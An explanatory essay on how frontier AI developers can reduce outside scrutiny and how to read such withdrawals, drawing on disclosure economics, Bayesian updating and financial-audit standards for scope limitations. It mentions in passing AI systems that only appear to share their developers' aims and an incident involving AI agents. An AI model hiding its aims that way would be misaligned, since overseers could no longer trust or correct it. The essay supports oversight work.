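# When AI Developers Withdraw from Outside Scrutiny: Warning Signs and How to Read Them

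## What does it mean for an AI developer to withdraw from scrutiny?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in the world. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the best. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples of such companies. They make claims about their models, for example that a model gives little help to someone trying to make a pathogen, or that its safeguards stop most misuse. The company making a claim holds most of the evidence for it, and outsiders see that evidence only if the company lets them.

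Scrutiny means any examination of a developer by people it does not control, such as evaluators, officials, researchers, journalists or members of the public. Verification is narrower and means checking a developer's claim against evidence the developer did not select. Brundage and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The stricter definition is more useful for judging developers, because evidence the developer chose is a weak test of its claims.

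Developers allow most scrutiny by choice, so they can stop allowing it. A withdrawal is an observable reduction in scrutiny that a developer previously allowed or promised.

### How outsiders learn about a developer

| Channel | Who controls it | Voluntary or required |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing by outside evaluators | The developer chooses the testers and agrees the scope, dates and publication terms | Voluntary |
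| Access for researchers | The developer, through accounts, special programmes and terms of use | Voluntary |
| System cards and safety frameworks | The developer writes them | Partly required by law, otherwise voluntary |
| Government testing bodies | The developer and the agency, by agreement | Voluntary in the US and the UK |
| Staff who speak | The employee, within the limits of contracts and whistleblower law | Voluntary for the employee |
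| Public use of the model | Anyone with an account, once the developer releases the model | The developer decides whether to release |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company has outside laboratories test its models before release. OpenAI gives them early versions of a model, in some cases with safeguards removed or with the model's written reasoning exposed. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all of them, and payment never depends on the results. The contract excerpts OpenAI published treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential, so a tester bound by that clause would need permission to tell the public how narrow its access had been. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the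 terms, since Brundage and colleagues found that such contracts are usually bespoke and not public.

According to the same paper, most evaluators had only the access that an ordinary user has as of December 2025. Developers could choose whether to take part in outside evaluation, and only a few did much of it. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

The published documents come from the developer too. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests, limits and risks. A safety framework is a standing policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when they appear. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes leave outside evaluators unnamed and often omit details of method. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks and protects whistleblowers, but a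 duty to publish a document does not give anyone the means to check it. Government bodies also test models, but they too need the developer's agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, from September 2026, therefore overstates slightly when it says that safety claims rely entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors that companies pick.

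Developers have the least control over scrutiny that comes from public use, because thousands of strangers choose what to try. But this scrutiny begins only when a model is released, and some models never are. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Britain's testing institute was the only government body outside the US to receive Mythos for safety testing. The institute released findings six days after the announcement. Most people outside the company had to rely on those findings because they couldn't use the model themselves.

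### The evaluators and testing bodies

Four organisations recur throughout the record.

- METR is a nonprofit that aims to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.
- Apollo Research, as Apollo Research (2024) described itself a year after its founding, is an evaluation organisation concerned with AI systems that only appear to share their developers' aims.
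- The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before and after release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models for national-security risks under agreements with developers.

Neither government body works as a regulator. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory power, and The New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models. The institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both accounts could be true if companies share some of their methods but withhold the training recipe. In the United States, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, of May 2026, announced agreements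 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a new set of hacking tests, whose details the White House settled that August, was also voluntary.

A testing body can also stop publishing for reasons unrelated to developers. By November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. NIST does list a draft guide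 from the center that is open for comment until February 2027, so it has not stopped publishing entirely. Still, anyone who notices fewer government test results should check whether the testing body or the developer stopped before blaming a company.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some private evaluators face attacks for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because its staff have social ties to AI companies, there are too few of them, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have. The point about revocation is sound, and it applies to nearly every voluntary arrangement. Gyges also suggests that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight, which is much harder to support,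 since a weak check can still find problems. These criticisms mean that a company might have a respectable reason to drop an evaluator.

### What counts as a withdrawal

A developer withdraws from scrutiny when it stops allowing something it used to allow, or refuses something it said it would allow. Without an earlier practice or promise, a lack of openness is not a withdrawal. If companies have never told the British institute how they train their models, for example, that may be a serious gap, but they haven't withdrawn anything by keeping it private.

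A developer can keep trade secrets without withdrawing from scrutiny. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information from the public: malicious actors could use part of it, and part of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are ordinary reasons, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential. But a developer can still show this information to people who will keep it secret, as companies already do when they show their accounts to financial auditors and potential buyers. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename. Secrecy becomes withdrawal when a developer starts withholding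 information that it used to show its checkers or publish.

Turning down one request for access does not necessarily mean a developer is withdrawing from scrutiny. The request may be insecure or badly designed, or the developer may already have too many to handle. When Britain's institute got access to Anthropic's Mythos, other governments' institutes did not, but any that had never tested an Anthropic model before release lost no access they previously had. It would be different if an institute had tested the last several models and was then left out.

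### Why a change tells outsiders something that a low level does not

Suppose one developer has never let outsiders test a model before release, while another gave testers three weeks with each of its last four models but only three days with the fifth. The first developer's policy could have many explanations, such as a cautious legal department, a small staff, a habit of secrecy, or something to hide. The second developer's cut has fewer possible explanations, because the company's longstanding habits didn't stop it from giving testers three weeks before. Something new must explain the change, such as a tighter release schedule, a leak, a quarrel with the tester, a change of management, or a result that the company doesn't want anyone to reproduce. Most of these explanations are innocent.

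A change in how much scrutiny a developer allows is new information about that developer, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the developer is. A company that has never allowed outside scrutiny may well be more dangerous than one that has cut back. And if outsiders reacted only to reductions, they would discourage companies from ever allowing scrutiny.

The baseline can also be a promise, in which case the same act can look like both progress and retreat. In September 2026, frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the phrase "employee level". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, describes assessments in which four organisations took part. Apollo Research's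 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) noted that this access appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. It falls short of the promise but is still a clear expansion over testing a finished model shortly before launch. Since OpenAI calls it a first phase, the fair course is to see whether later phases widen access.

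Scrutiny can also become less useful even if the developer changes nothing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses risks that arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally. Its example is a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where the trouble began long before any final version existed. A developer that kept offering the same test of each final version would not have withdrawn by the definition above, but outsiders would know less and less about what matters.

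### The forms a withdrawal takes

- A developer ends access, so that evaluators or researchers no longer get the models, data or interviews they used to get.
- It replaces its evaluators or restricts them, and testing continues with less time, a narrower question or tighter control over publication.
- It keeps a model in-house. Internal-only deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, rules out public use and may remove the occasion for pre-release testing.
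- It publishes less, by leaving out a system card, delaying it or thinning it.
- It rewrites a promise. In a silent revision, the developer's own account of the changes does not identify a material one.
- It restrains staff and critics, for instance through exit contracts, legal threats or closed accounts.

Restriction is the hardest of these to see, because the developer can still truthfully say that outsiders test its models. Nominal access exists on paper but is too narrow, brief or restricted for an evaluator to reach or publish a conclusion. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access, have too few resources, or produce findings that carry little weight in the company's decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators keep full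 editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose the nature of their access and the terms they work under. Disclosure matters because evaluators who are free to describe the limits they work under can report when those limits tighten. Apollo Research obtained this freedom for its OpenAI pilot and treats it as essential, whereas the contract terms OpenAI published a year earlier made the agreement itself confidential.

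Short or limited access is not always nominal. Six weeks may be enough to judge one set of internal tests but far too short to judge a whole company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is harder to classify. METR had deep access and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The access was real, because METR reached a conclusion and published it, although readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

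### Motive

A withdrawal is strategic if the developer makes it to keep outsiders from finding or confirming something. Outsiders cannot observe this motive, but they can observe what the developer did, when it acted, what reason it gave and what else was changing at the time. Even full access to the minutes of the developer's meetings might not establish the motive, since one executive may want an outside tester gone because of a leak while another is glad to avoid the tester's report.

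Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had seen the redacted material and had the right to say whether its findings depended on it. METR used that right, listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers who see only the gap in the text cannot tell whether the developer is protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a damaging fact, and after most withdrawals they have no outside reviewer to ask.

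## Why would refusing to be checked tell outsiders anything?

When a developer ends an evaluator's access, outsiders can't see the result the evaluator would have produced, but they can still ask what kind of developer would choose to prevent it. In 1981 two economists worked out when it is sound to draw conclusions from such a choice, using the case of a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who does not. They found that, under certain conditions, the seller gains nothing by keeping quiet, because sensible buyers assume the worst about a silent seller's product, a result economists call unraveling. These conditions rarely all hold for AI developers, and how much a refusal reveals depends on which conditions fail.

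### The argument, round by round

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he labels a box "at least six", buyers can infer that it contains exactly six, because if it held seven he could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he puts no label on the box, buyers should conclude that it is empty.

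Suppose a thorough outside check would give each of a large group of AI developers a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally common. Each developer knows its own score and wants outsiders to think it is as high as possible. At first nobody agrees to a check, so outsiders assume every developer scores the average, 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 does better by agreeing, so it agrees. Those still refusing score between 0 and 0.5, so outsiders now assume they score 0.25. A developer at 0.4 benefited from refusing when outsiders assumed 0.5, but now it does better by agreeing, as does everyone else above 0.25. The average of the rest falls to 0.125. After ten rounds, only developers below about 0.001 still refuse.

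The rounds are only a way of explaining the result. Grossman's buyers reach it without any history with the seller, because they can work through all the steps before they buy.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any piece but cannot misreport it, and he earns more commission the more he sells. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything that matters to the purchase.

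The result depends on five conditions, and each is doubtful for AI:

- The developer cannot lie. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, calls evidence of this kind hard information, and gives an audit as an example of what can make it hard. A developer's account of its own tests is softer than that.
- Checking is free, and the claim is precise enough to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" resembles the boast. "Our model completed none of these forty hacking tasks" is closer to the diamond's weight.
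- The developer has the evidence, and outsiders know that it has. Milgrom admits that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is a lot to assume.
- Everyone agrees on which results are good. A high score on a hacking test might please a developer's investors and alarm officials, so the developer may not want to show it to both.
- Outsiders draw the inference and act on it. Milgrom describes another possible outcome, which he considers unnatural, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful.

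Milgrom relaxed one of these assumptions himself. He supposed that the buyer could take in only a few of the salesman's many observations. He found that the salesman could then report his best few, and the buyer would assume that the rest were no better than the worst one reported. A reader could treat a system card the same way. If it gives twelve favourable results and the developer probably ran hundreds of tests, the reader should expect the other results to be no better than the weakest of the twelve, but has no reason to assume that they are terrible.

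### When being checked is costly

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia later modeled costly disclosure. In his 1983 model, a manager always knows the firm's value, but disclosing it has a fixed cost. Here that cost, c, is measured in the same units as the score, so c = 0.1 hurts a developer as much as outsiders believing its score is 0.1 lower.

Let t be the score at which a developer is indifferent between accepting the check and refusing it. Everyone below t refuses. Outsiders therefore value a refusing developer at the average of all scores between 0 and t, which is t/2. A developer at t that accepts the check gets t − c. Setting the two equal gives:

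t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If the check costs 0.1, every developer worth less than 0.2 refuses, and outsiders correctly value the refusers at 0.1, their average. A developer worth 0.15 would have only 0.05 left after paying for the check, so it prefers to refuse and be valued at 0.1. If the check costs 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.6, so even some better-than-average developers refuse. Once the cost reaches 0.5, every developer refuses, and outsiders learn nothing from a refusal.

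The general pattern holds even if scores are not evenly spread. According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001), Verrecchia showed that the threshold for disclosure rises with the fixed cost of disclosing. In later work, Verrecchia showed that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms a firm more. If that carries over to AI, better tests should make a refusal more revealing.

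For an AI developer, the cost includes engineers' time, a delayed release and the risk that trade secrets or the model itself will leak. Only costs that the developer would bear even with an excellent result belong in c. Bad publicity from a bad result is excluded, because outsiders are worried that the developer is refusing in order to avoid it. Some of the costs in c will shrink as evaluators get better at security. If c falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.04, and the same refusal should lead outsiders to expect a much worse result.

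The model also applies to a developer that used to accept checks and then stops. A developer with a score of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 accepts the check, because its score is well above the threshold of 0.2. It will stop if its score falls below 0.2, or if the cost rises above 0.25 and outsiders can see the rise. If they can't see it, they will still value refusers at 0.1, and the developer should put up with a cost of almost 0.4 before it refuses. So a developer with a real but invisible cost has a good reason to show outsiders that cost, for instance by letting an evaluator see the details of a leak in confidence. A developer that offers no explanation passes up this chance, which counts somewhat against it.

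Grossman considered a harder case, where checking is too expensive for anyone to do. A seller can then offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers should suspect a seller who offers less than full cover, because he would gain from the weaker contract only at their expense. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for specified harms. This would work for a faulty coding tool but not for a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the damage.

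### When there may be nothing to show

Ronald Dye (1985) and then Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, dropped a different condition. In their models disclosure can be free, but some managers have no information to disclose and cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from managers who have no information.

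Suppose that a share q of developers has evidence of its score, and the rest have none. Let t again be the score below which a developer with evidence keeps quiet. The silent developers are then of two kinds. A share 1 − q of all developers has no evidence, and these average 1/2. A share qt is hiding a score below t, and these average t/2. The average score of everyone who is silent is therefore:

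[(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

A developer exactly at t is indifferent between showing its evidence and passing for this average, so the average must equal t. Multiplying out gives:

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

The positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

If three quarters of developers have evidence, t = (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1/3. In a group of 100 developers, 25 have no evidence and another 25 are hiding a score below 1/3. Outsiders see 50 silent developers and cannot tell the two kinds apart.

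| Share with evidence (q) | Score below which developers hide it (t) | Share of all developers that is silent | Share of the silent that is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The last column matters most for judging a developer. Most silent companies are innocent when few companies have evidence, but most are hiding something when nearly all have it, even though far fewer are silent.

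An AI developer can lack evidence for legitimate reasons. It may not have run the test yet, qualified testers may have no time, or nobody may know how to measure the property in question. The last reason is common in AI safety. For example, a developer might sincerely want to prove that its model has no hidden aims, but there is no accepted way to do so. A developer's silence therefore means little if nobody can measure the property, but it means more if every rival reports results on a standard test. A developer that showed outsiders good evidence before can't easily claim to have none now, unless its new model has abilities that the old tests don't cover.

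In the model, developers lack evidence only by chance. This assumption is generous to them, because a company can also avoid having evidence by never running a test whose result it fears. "We have not tested for that" is therefore a better excuse when the test is difficult or expensive than when it would take an afternoon.

Outsiders sometimes learn later that a developer had evidence it didn't share. Jung and Kwon suggest that outsiders can identify withholding when bad news emerges from another source and managers then produce information showing that it is less bad than feared. In AI, this might happen if a researcher reported that a model helps with some dangerous task, and the developer replied the next day with months-old internal tests showing that the problem was small. The tests would reassure outsiders about the model but also show that the developer had withheld relevant results.

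### Whether people draw the inference

Unraveling requires outsiders to assume the worst about silence, and experiments suggest that many people don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so silence was bad news. But without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about it. The senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

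Film studios offer a test outside the laboratory, because they normally show a film to critics before it opens but sometimes withhold it. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) compared the revenues of 1,303 films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30 percent more revenue at the US box office. A companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), describes the full data, which covered all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of these films from critics. The critics' scores for the withheld films, published after they opened, averaged 30 out of 100, and none reached 67.

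So a filmgoer who assumed that a film withheld from critics was poor would usually have been right, but many people apparently bought tickets anyway. Two other findings fit this explanation. Fans rated withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than films of comparable quality that critics had seen, which suggests they were disappointed. The revenue advantage was also weaker in Mexico, where films typically open later and people can already read the American reviews.

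Brown and colleagues warn that they have not proved that withholding films caused the higher revenue. Studios choose which films to withhold, and they might pick bad films with some hidden selling point, such as a brilliant trailer. They looked for signs of this and found the opposite, as heavy marketing was associated with lower revenue for withheld films. The revenue gain was clear only from 2006 to 2009, when studios withheld about 18 percent of the films in the main comparison. From 2000 to 2005 they withheld about 6 percent, with no statistically significant gain. Brown and colleagues suspect that studios were quicker to learn that audiences were forgiving than audiences were to become suspicious, though they accept that there may be other explanations.

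The studios seem to have done well because not everyone guessed they were hiding something. This weakens a common defence of silent companies, that hiding something would be foolish because everyone would guess. The public is likely to be at least as forgiving of silent AI developers, because people rarely find out afterwards whether a developer had anything to hide, and so don't get the feedback that might make them more skeptical. Officials, insurers and large customers may be harder to fool.

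The same findings also make a refusal weaker evidence that a developer is among the very worst. If outsiders naively treat every refuser as average, at 0.5, then every developer below 0.5 will refuse, and the refusers will average 0.25. As a group they are worse than the developers that accept checks, but most of them are well above zero, so outsiders would be wrong to infer from the full unraveling argument that they are all at the bottom.

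### How far one sign should move belief

Since the conditions for unraveling hold only in part, outsiders need a way to raise their suspicion by degrees. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, provides one. It is simplest in terms of odds, the form Milgrom uses to define good and bad news:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if a developer is hiding something than if it isn't. Suppose that 10 of 100 developers are hiding something serious, that 40 percent of those 10 cut their testers' access in a given year, and that 10 percent of the other 90 do so for innocent reasons. The likelihood ratio is 4. Outsiders will see 4 guilty developers and 9 innocent ones cut access, so the chance that any one of these 13 is hiding something is 4/13, or about 31 percent. The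 odds that a developer is hiding something have risen from 1:9 before it cut access to 4:9 after.

That is three times the original probability of guilt, but the developer is still probably innocent, because innocent developers are so much more numerous that even a small fraction of them outnumbers the guilty ones. The base rate of guilt can matter as much as the warning sign.

| Belief before the sign | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 4 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
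|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 53% |
| 30% | 46% | 63% | 81% |

All of these inputs are illustrative. Researchers have measured how common fraud is among ordinary companies, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI developers hiding safety problems. An honest user of the table would check whether the conclusion holds across several rows and columns.

This calculation also applies to the earlier models. When three quarters of developers have evidence, a quarter of all developers are hiding a score below 1/3, and all of these are silent. Of the remaining three quarters, only the third that has no evidence is silent. Silence is therefore three times as likely from a developer that is hiding something as from one that is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. This raises the odds from 1 to 3 to even, the 50 percent in the table above. Costs have the same effect as missing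 evidence. Both give innocent developers a reason to refuse, and the more often they have one, the closer the likelihood ratio comes to 1.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, although usually weaker. In the example, 6 of the 10 guilty developers and 81 of the 90 innocent ones let their testers keep their access. The chance that one of these developers is hiding something is 6/87, or about 7 percent, down from 10 percent. Continued access is only mildly reassuring here because most of the guilty developers also allow it.

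### Several signs with one cause

Withdrawals often come in groups. In a single release, a developer might shorten outside testing, publish its system card late and leave out an evaluator it used before. These signs may share a cause, so multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence. If each sign has a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplying them gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which would raise a 10 percent suspicion to 88 percent.

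Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if one sign doesn't make the others more likely, both among developers who are hiding something and among those who aren't. That is doubtful in this example. Suppose a rival's launch made the company bring its release forward by a month. The rush would shorten the testing, delay the document and leave no time to sign a contract with the second evaluator. If the last two signs always follow from the first, whether or not the company has anything to hide, they add no evidence. The combined likelihood ratio is still 4, and the probability that the company is hiding something is still 31 percent.

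Most real cases will fall between these extremes. Each further sign should count only for what it adds to those already known. Suppose that, once testing has been cut short, the system card comes out late in 90 percent of guilty cases and 75 percent of innocent ones. The late card then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. This brings the combined ratio to 4 × 1.2, or 4.8, and raises suspicion from 31 percent to about 35 percent. Multiplying 4 by 4, as if the two signs were independent, would give 64 percent.

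A shared cause is a problem only when innocent developers can have it too. If three signs tend to occur together because concealment produces all of them, multiplying their strengths as evidence is fine. So a second sign adds the most evidence when the innocent explanation for the first can't account for it. A rushed release might explain a short test and a late document, but it wouldn't explain a legal threat against a former employee who had talked about the test.

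Observers also need to count the signs that did not appear. Someone who watches for twenty signs, each of which appears at 10 percent of innocent developers in a year, should expect to find two at an innocent developer. Reporting those two without mentioning the eighteen that were absent would make the developer look guilty.

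## What do auditors do when a client blocks their checks?

Anyone who lists warning signs after seeing what a company did will be tempted to include whatever it did. Financial auditors are less able to do this because the bodies that write their standards publish the signs in advance. The standards also include instructions for auditors when a client blocks a check.

An auditor here is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them. It looks for material misstatements, which are errors or falsehoods large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which countries such as Ireland and Malaysia use,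 sometimes with their own additions.

### Signs in the dealings between auditor and client

The IAASB's revised fraud standard, *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, though the IAASB encourages countries to consider adopting it early. For a company whose accounts follow the calendar year, it first applies to the 2027 accounts.

The full text, as reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), has an appendix of circumstances that may indicate fraud. One group concerns the relationship between the auditor and management:

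- "Denial of access to records, facilities, certain employees, customers, suppliers, or others" who may have evidence. A separate entry covers the staff who run and secure key computer systems.
- "Unusual delays by the entity in providing requested information."
- "Undue time pressures imposed by management" to settle complex or contentious issues.
- "Complaints by management about the conduct of the audit", or intimidation of the auditor's staff, particularly over how they assess evidence.
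- Unwillingness to let the auditor meet the company's board in private, or write to a third party such as a bank to confirm what the company has told it.

The PCAOB's *AS 2810*, an American standard on evaluating audit results, has a very similar list. The list includes management pressure on the auditor's staff but not complaints about the audit. There is some reason to leave complaints out, since a client who complains may be right.

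The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, a fraud standard whose original text dates from 2002, lists some of the same behaviour among its risk factors, which are conditions that give people a motive for fraud, an opportunity to commit it or an attitude that excuses it. One risk factor is a "strained" relationship between management and its present or previous auditor. The examples are frequent disputes, unreasonable deadlines, restrictions on access to people or information, and domineering behaviour, especially attempts to influence the scope of the audit or the choice of staff who work on it. The revised ISA 240 gives almost the same examples. Because both standards include the previous auditor, a strained relationship still counts as a risk factor after the company changes audit firms.

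None of these signs proves fraud. According to AS 2401, several kinds of suspicious finding can have innocent causes, such as a misfiled document, an honest bookkeeping error or a colleague's mistaken accusation. Auditors must "avoid assumptions that management is honest or dishonest". When they see a warning sign, they reassess the risk of fraud and change their tests if necessary. They might arrive unannounced to count cash or stock, or interview staff in the part of the business that worries them. The revised ISA 240 requires auditors to make their choice of tests somewhat unpredictable.

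An auditor usually responds to a warning sign by checking more. An outside evaluator of AI models often can't, because the developer agrees to the scope and dates beforehand and can refuse an extension.

The standards don't specify how much weight auditors should give each sign. The order of the risk factors in ISA 240 doesn't reflect their importance or frequency. Neither body estimates how much more common a sign is at fraudulent companies than at honest ones, so researchers have had to study that separately.

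### From a blocked check to an opinion

Auditors use the term "scope limitation" when they can't obtain the evidence they need for an opinion. The IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, which covers periods ending on or after 15 December 2016, gives three possible causes:

- Circumstances are outside the company's control. Its records may no longer exist, or the authorities may have seized them.
- The nature or timing of the auditor's work gets in the way. The company may have appointed the auditor too late for it to watch the annual stock count, for example.
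- Management imposes the limit, perhaps by keeping the auditor away from the count.

The effect on the auditor's opinion depends on how much evidence is missing, whatever the cause. But when management imposes the limit, the auditor takes extra steps and may also raise its estimate of the risk of fraud. Auditors can therefore work out how much they don't know without first establishing why the client refused.

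Take a retailer that reports $50 million of stock and won't let its auditor watch the count. If the auditor thinks this is likely to affect its opinion, it goes through the following steps:

1. It asks management to remove the limitation.
2. If management refuses, it tells the company's board, unless the directors all manage the company themselves.
3. It looks for other evidence. It might count the stock at a later date and work backwards through deliveries and sales. If this gives it enough evidence, there is no scope limitation, and the auditor need not modify its opinion.
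4. If it still lacks evidence, it judges how far the accounts could be wrong. If the possible error is material but not "pervasive", it gives a qualified opinion, which might be that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the unchecked stock.
5. If the possible error is also pervasive, and a qualified opinion would understate how serious the situation is, the auditor resigns where this is practicable and legal. If it can't resign before it reports, it issues a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that it expresses no opinion on the accounts.

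An error is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns disclosures that readers need in order to understand them. Stock worth $50 million might be a small item for a supermarket chain but most of what a jewellery dealer owns.

An auditor that resigns may leave the public uninformed. ISA 705 partly addresses this: before resigning, the auditor must tell the board about any misstatements it found that would have changed its opinion. An auditor that has almost finished may complete what it can, publish a disclaimer explaining the limitation, and then resign. Some auditors can't resign because the law requires them to finish the job, as it may in audits of public bodies.

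National rules can also require auditors to tell the authorities when they leave. Under *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), issued by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, auditors of Irish companies generally have one month after leaving to notify the regulator and, if they resigned, give the reason. They must do this even if they have nothing to report to shareholders or creditors.

### "We could not check" and "we found something wrong"

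ISA 705 sets out which opinion an auditor should give in each situation:

| What the auditor knows | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| It has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| It could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An adverse opinion is a finding that requires sufficient evidence, which an auditor who issues a disclaimer doesn't have. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the retailer's accounts is therefore not accusing anyone of inventing stock. The stock may all be there, and management may have had a foolish but honest reason for keeping the auditor out.

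Without the disclaimer, the auditor would have to either approve the accounts, which would reward the refusal, or call them false without enough evidence. The disclaimer lets the auditor record the refusal without judging the motive. It also leaves the company to resolve the uncertainty, which it can usually do by allowing the checks.

Several rules keep a disclaimer from reading like mild approval. The auditor must write that the company "engaged" it to audit the accounts, not that it audited them. It must explain why it couldn't get the evidence, and it must still report any other problems it found. It can't add a clean opinion on one part of the accounts, and it normally leaves out the usual discussion of other important audit matters, since this could make the accounts look more credible than they are. Similarly, the auditor may not use the phrase "subject to" in a qualified opinion because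 it isn't clear or forceful enough.

The ban on partial approval would matter a good deal for AI. A developer might let an evaluator test a model's hacking skills but not its knowledge of dangerous biology, and the hacking results might be reassuring. If the evaluator published only those results, the report would be accurate, but many readers would think the model had passed an outside safety test. An evaluator who modelled the report on an auditor's disclaimer would begin by stating that the developer had not allowed the biology tests.

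A scope limitation restricts what the checker can see, and a checker may see evidence that readers can't. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, for example, was not equivalent to an auditor's disclaimer, because METR itself had seen the evidence.

American rules are stricter when a company assesses itself. The *Financial Reporting Manual*, written by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, covers the reports managers must make on internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts reliable. Managers must conclude that the controls are either effective or not. With a few exceptions, such as a business bought too recently to assess, they can't report that they were unable to check some of the controls, and must instead decide whether the gap is serious enough to call the controls ineffective. An outside auditor of the same controls can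 disclaim an opinion, although SEC staff expect this to be rare and want to discuss it before the company files the report.

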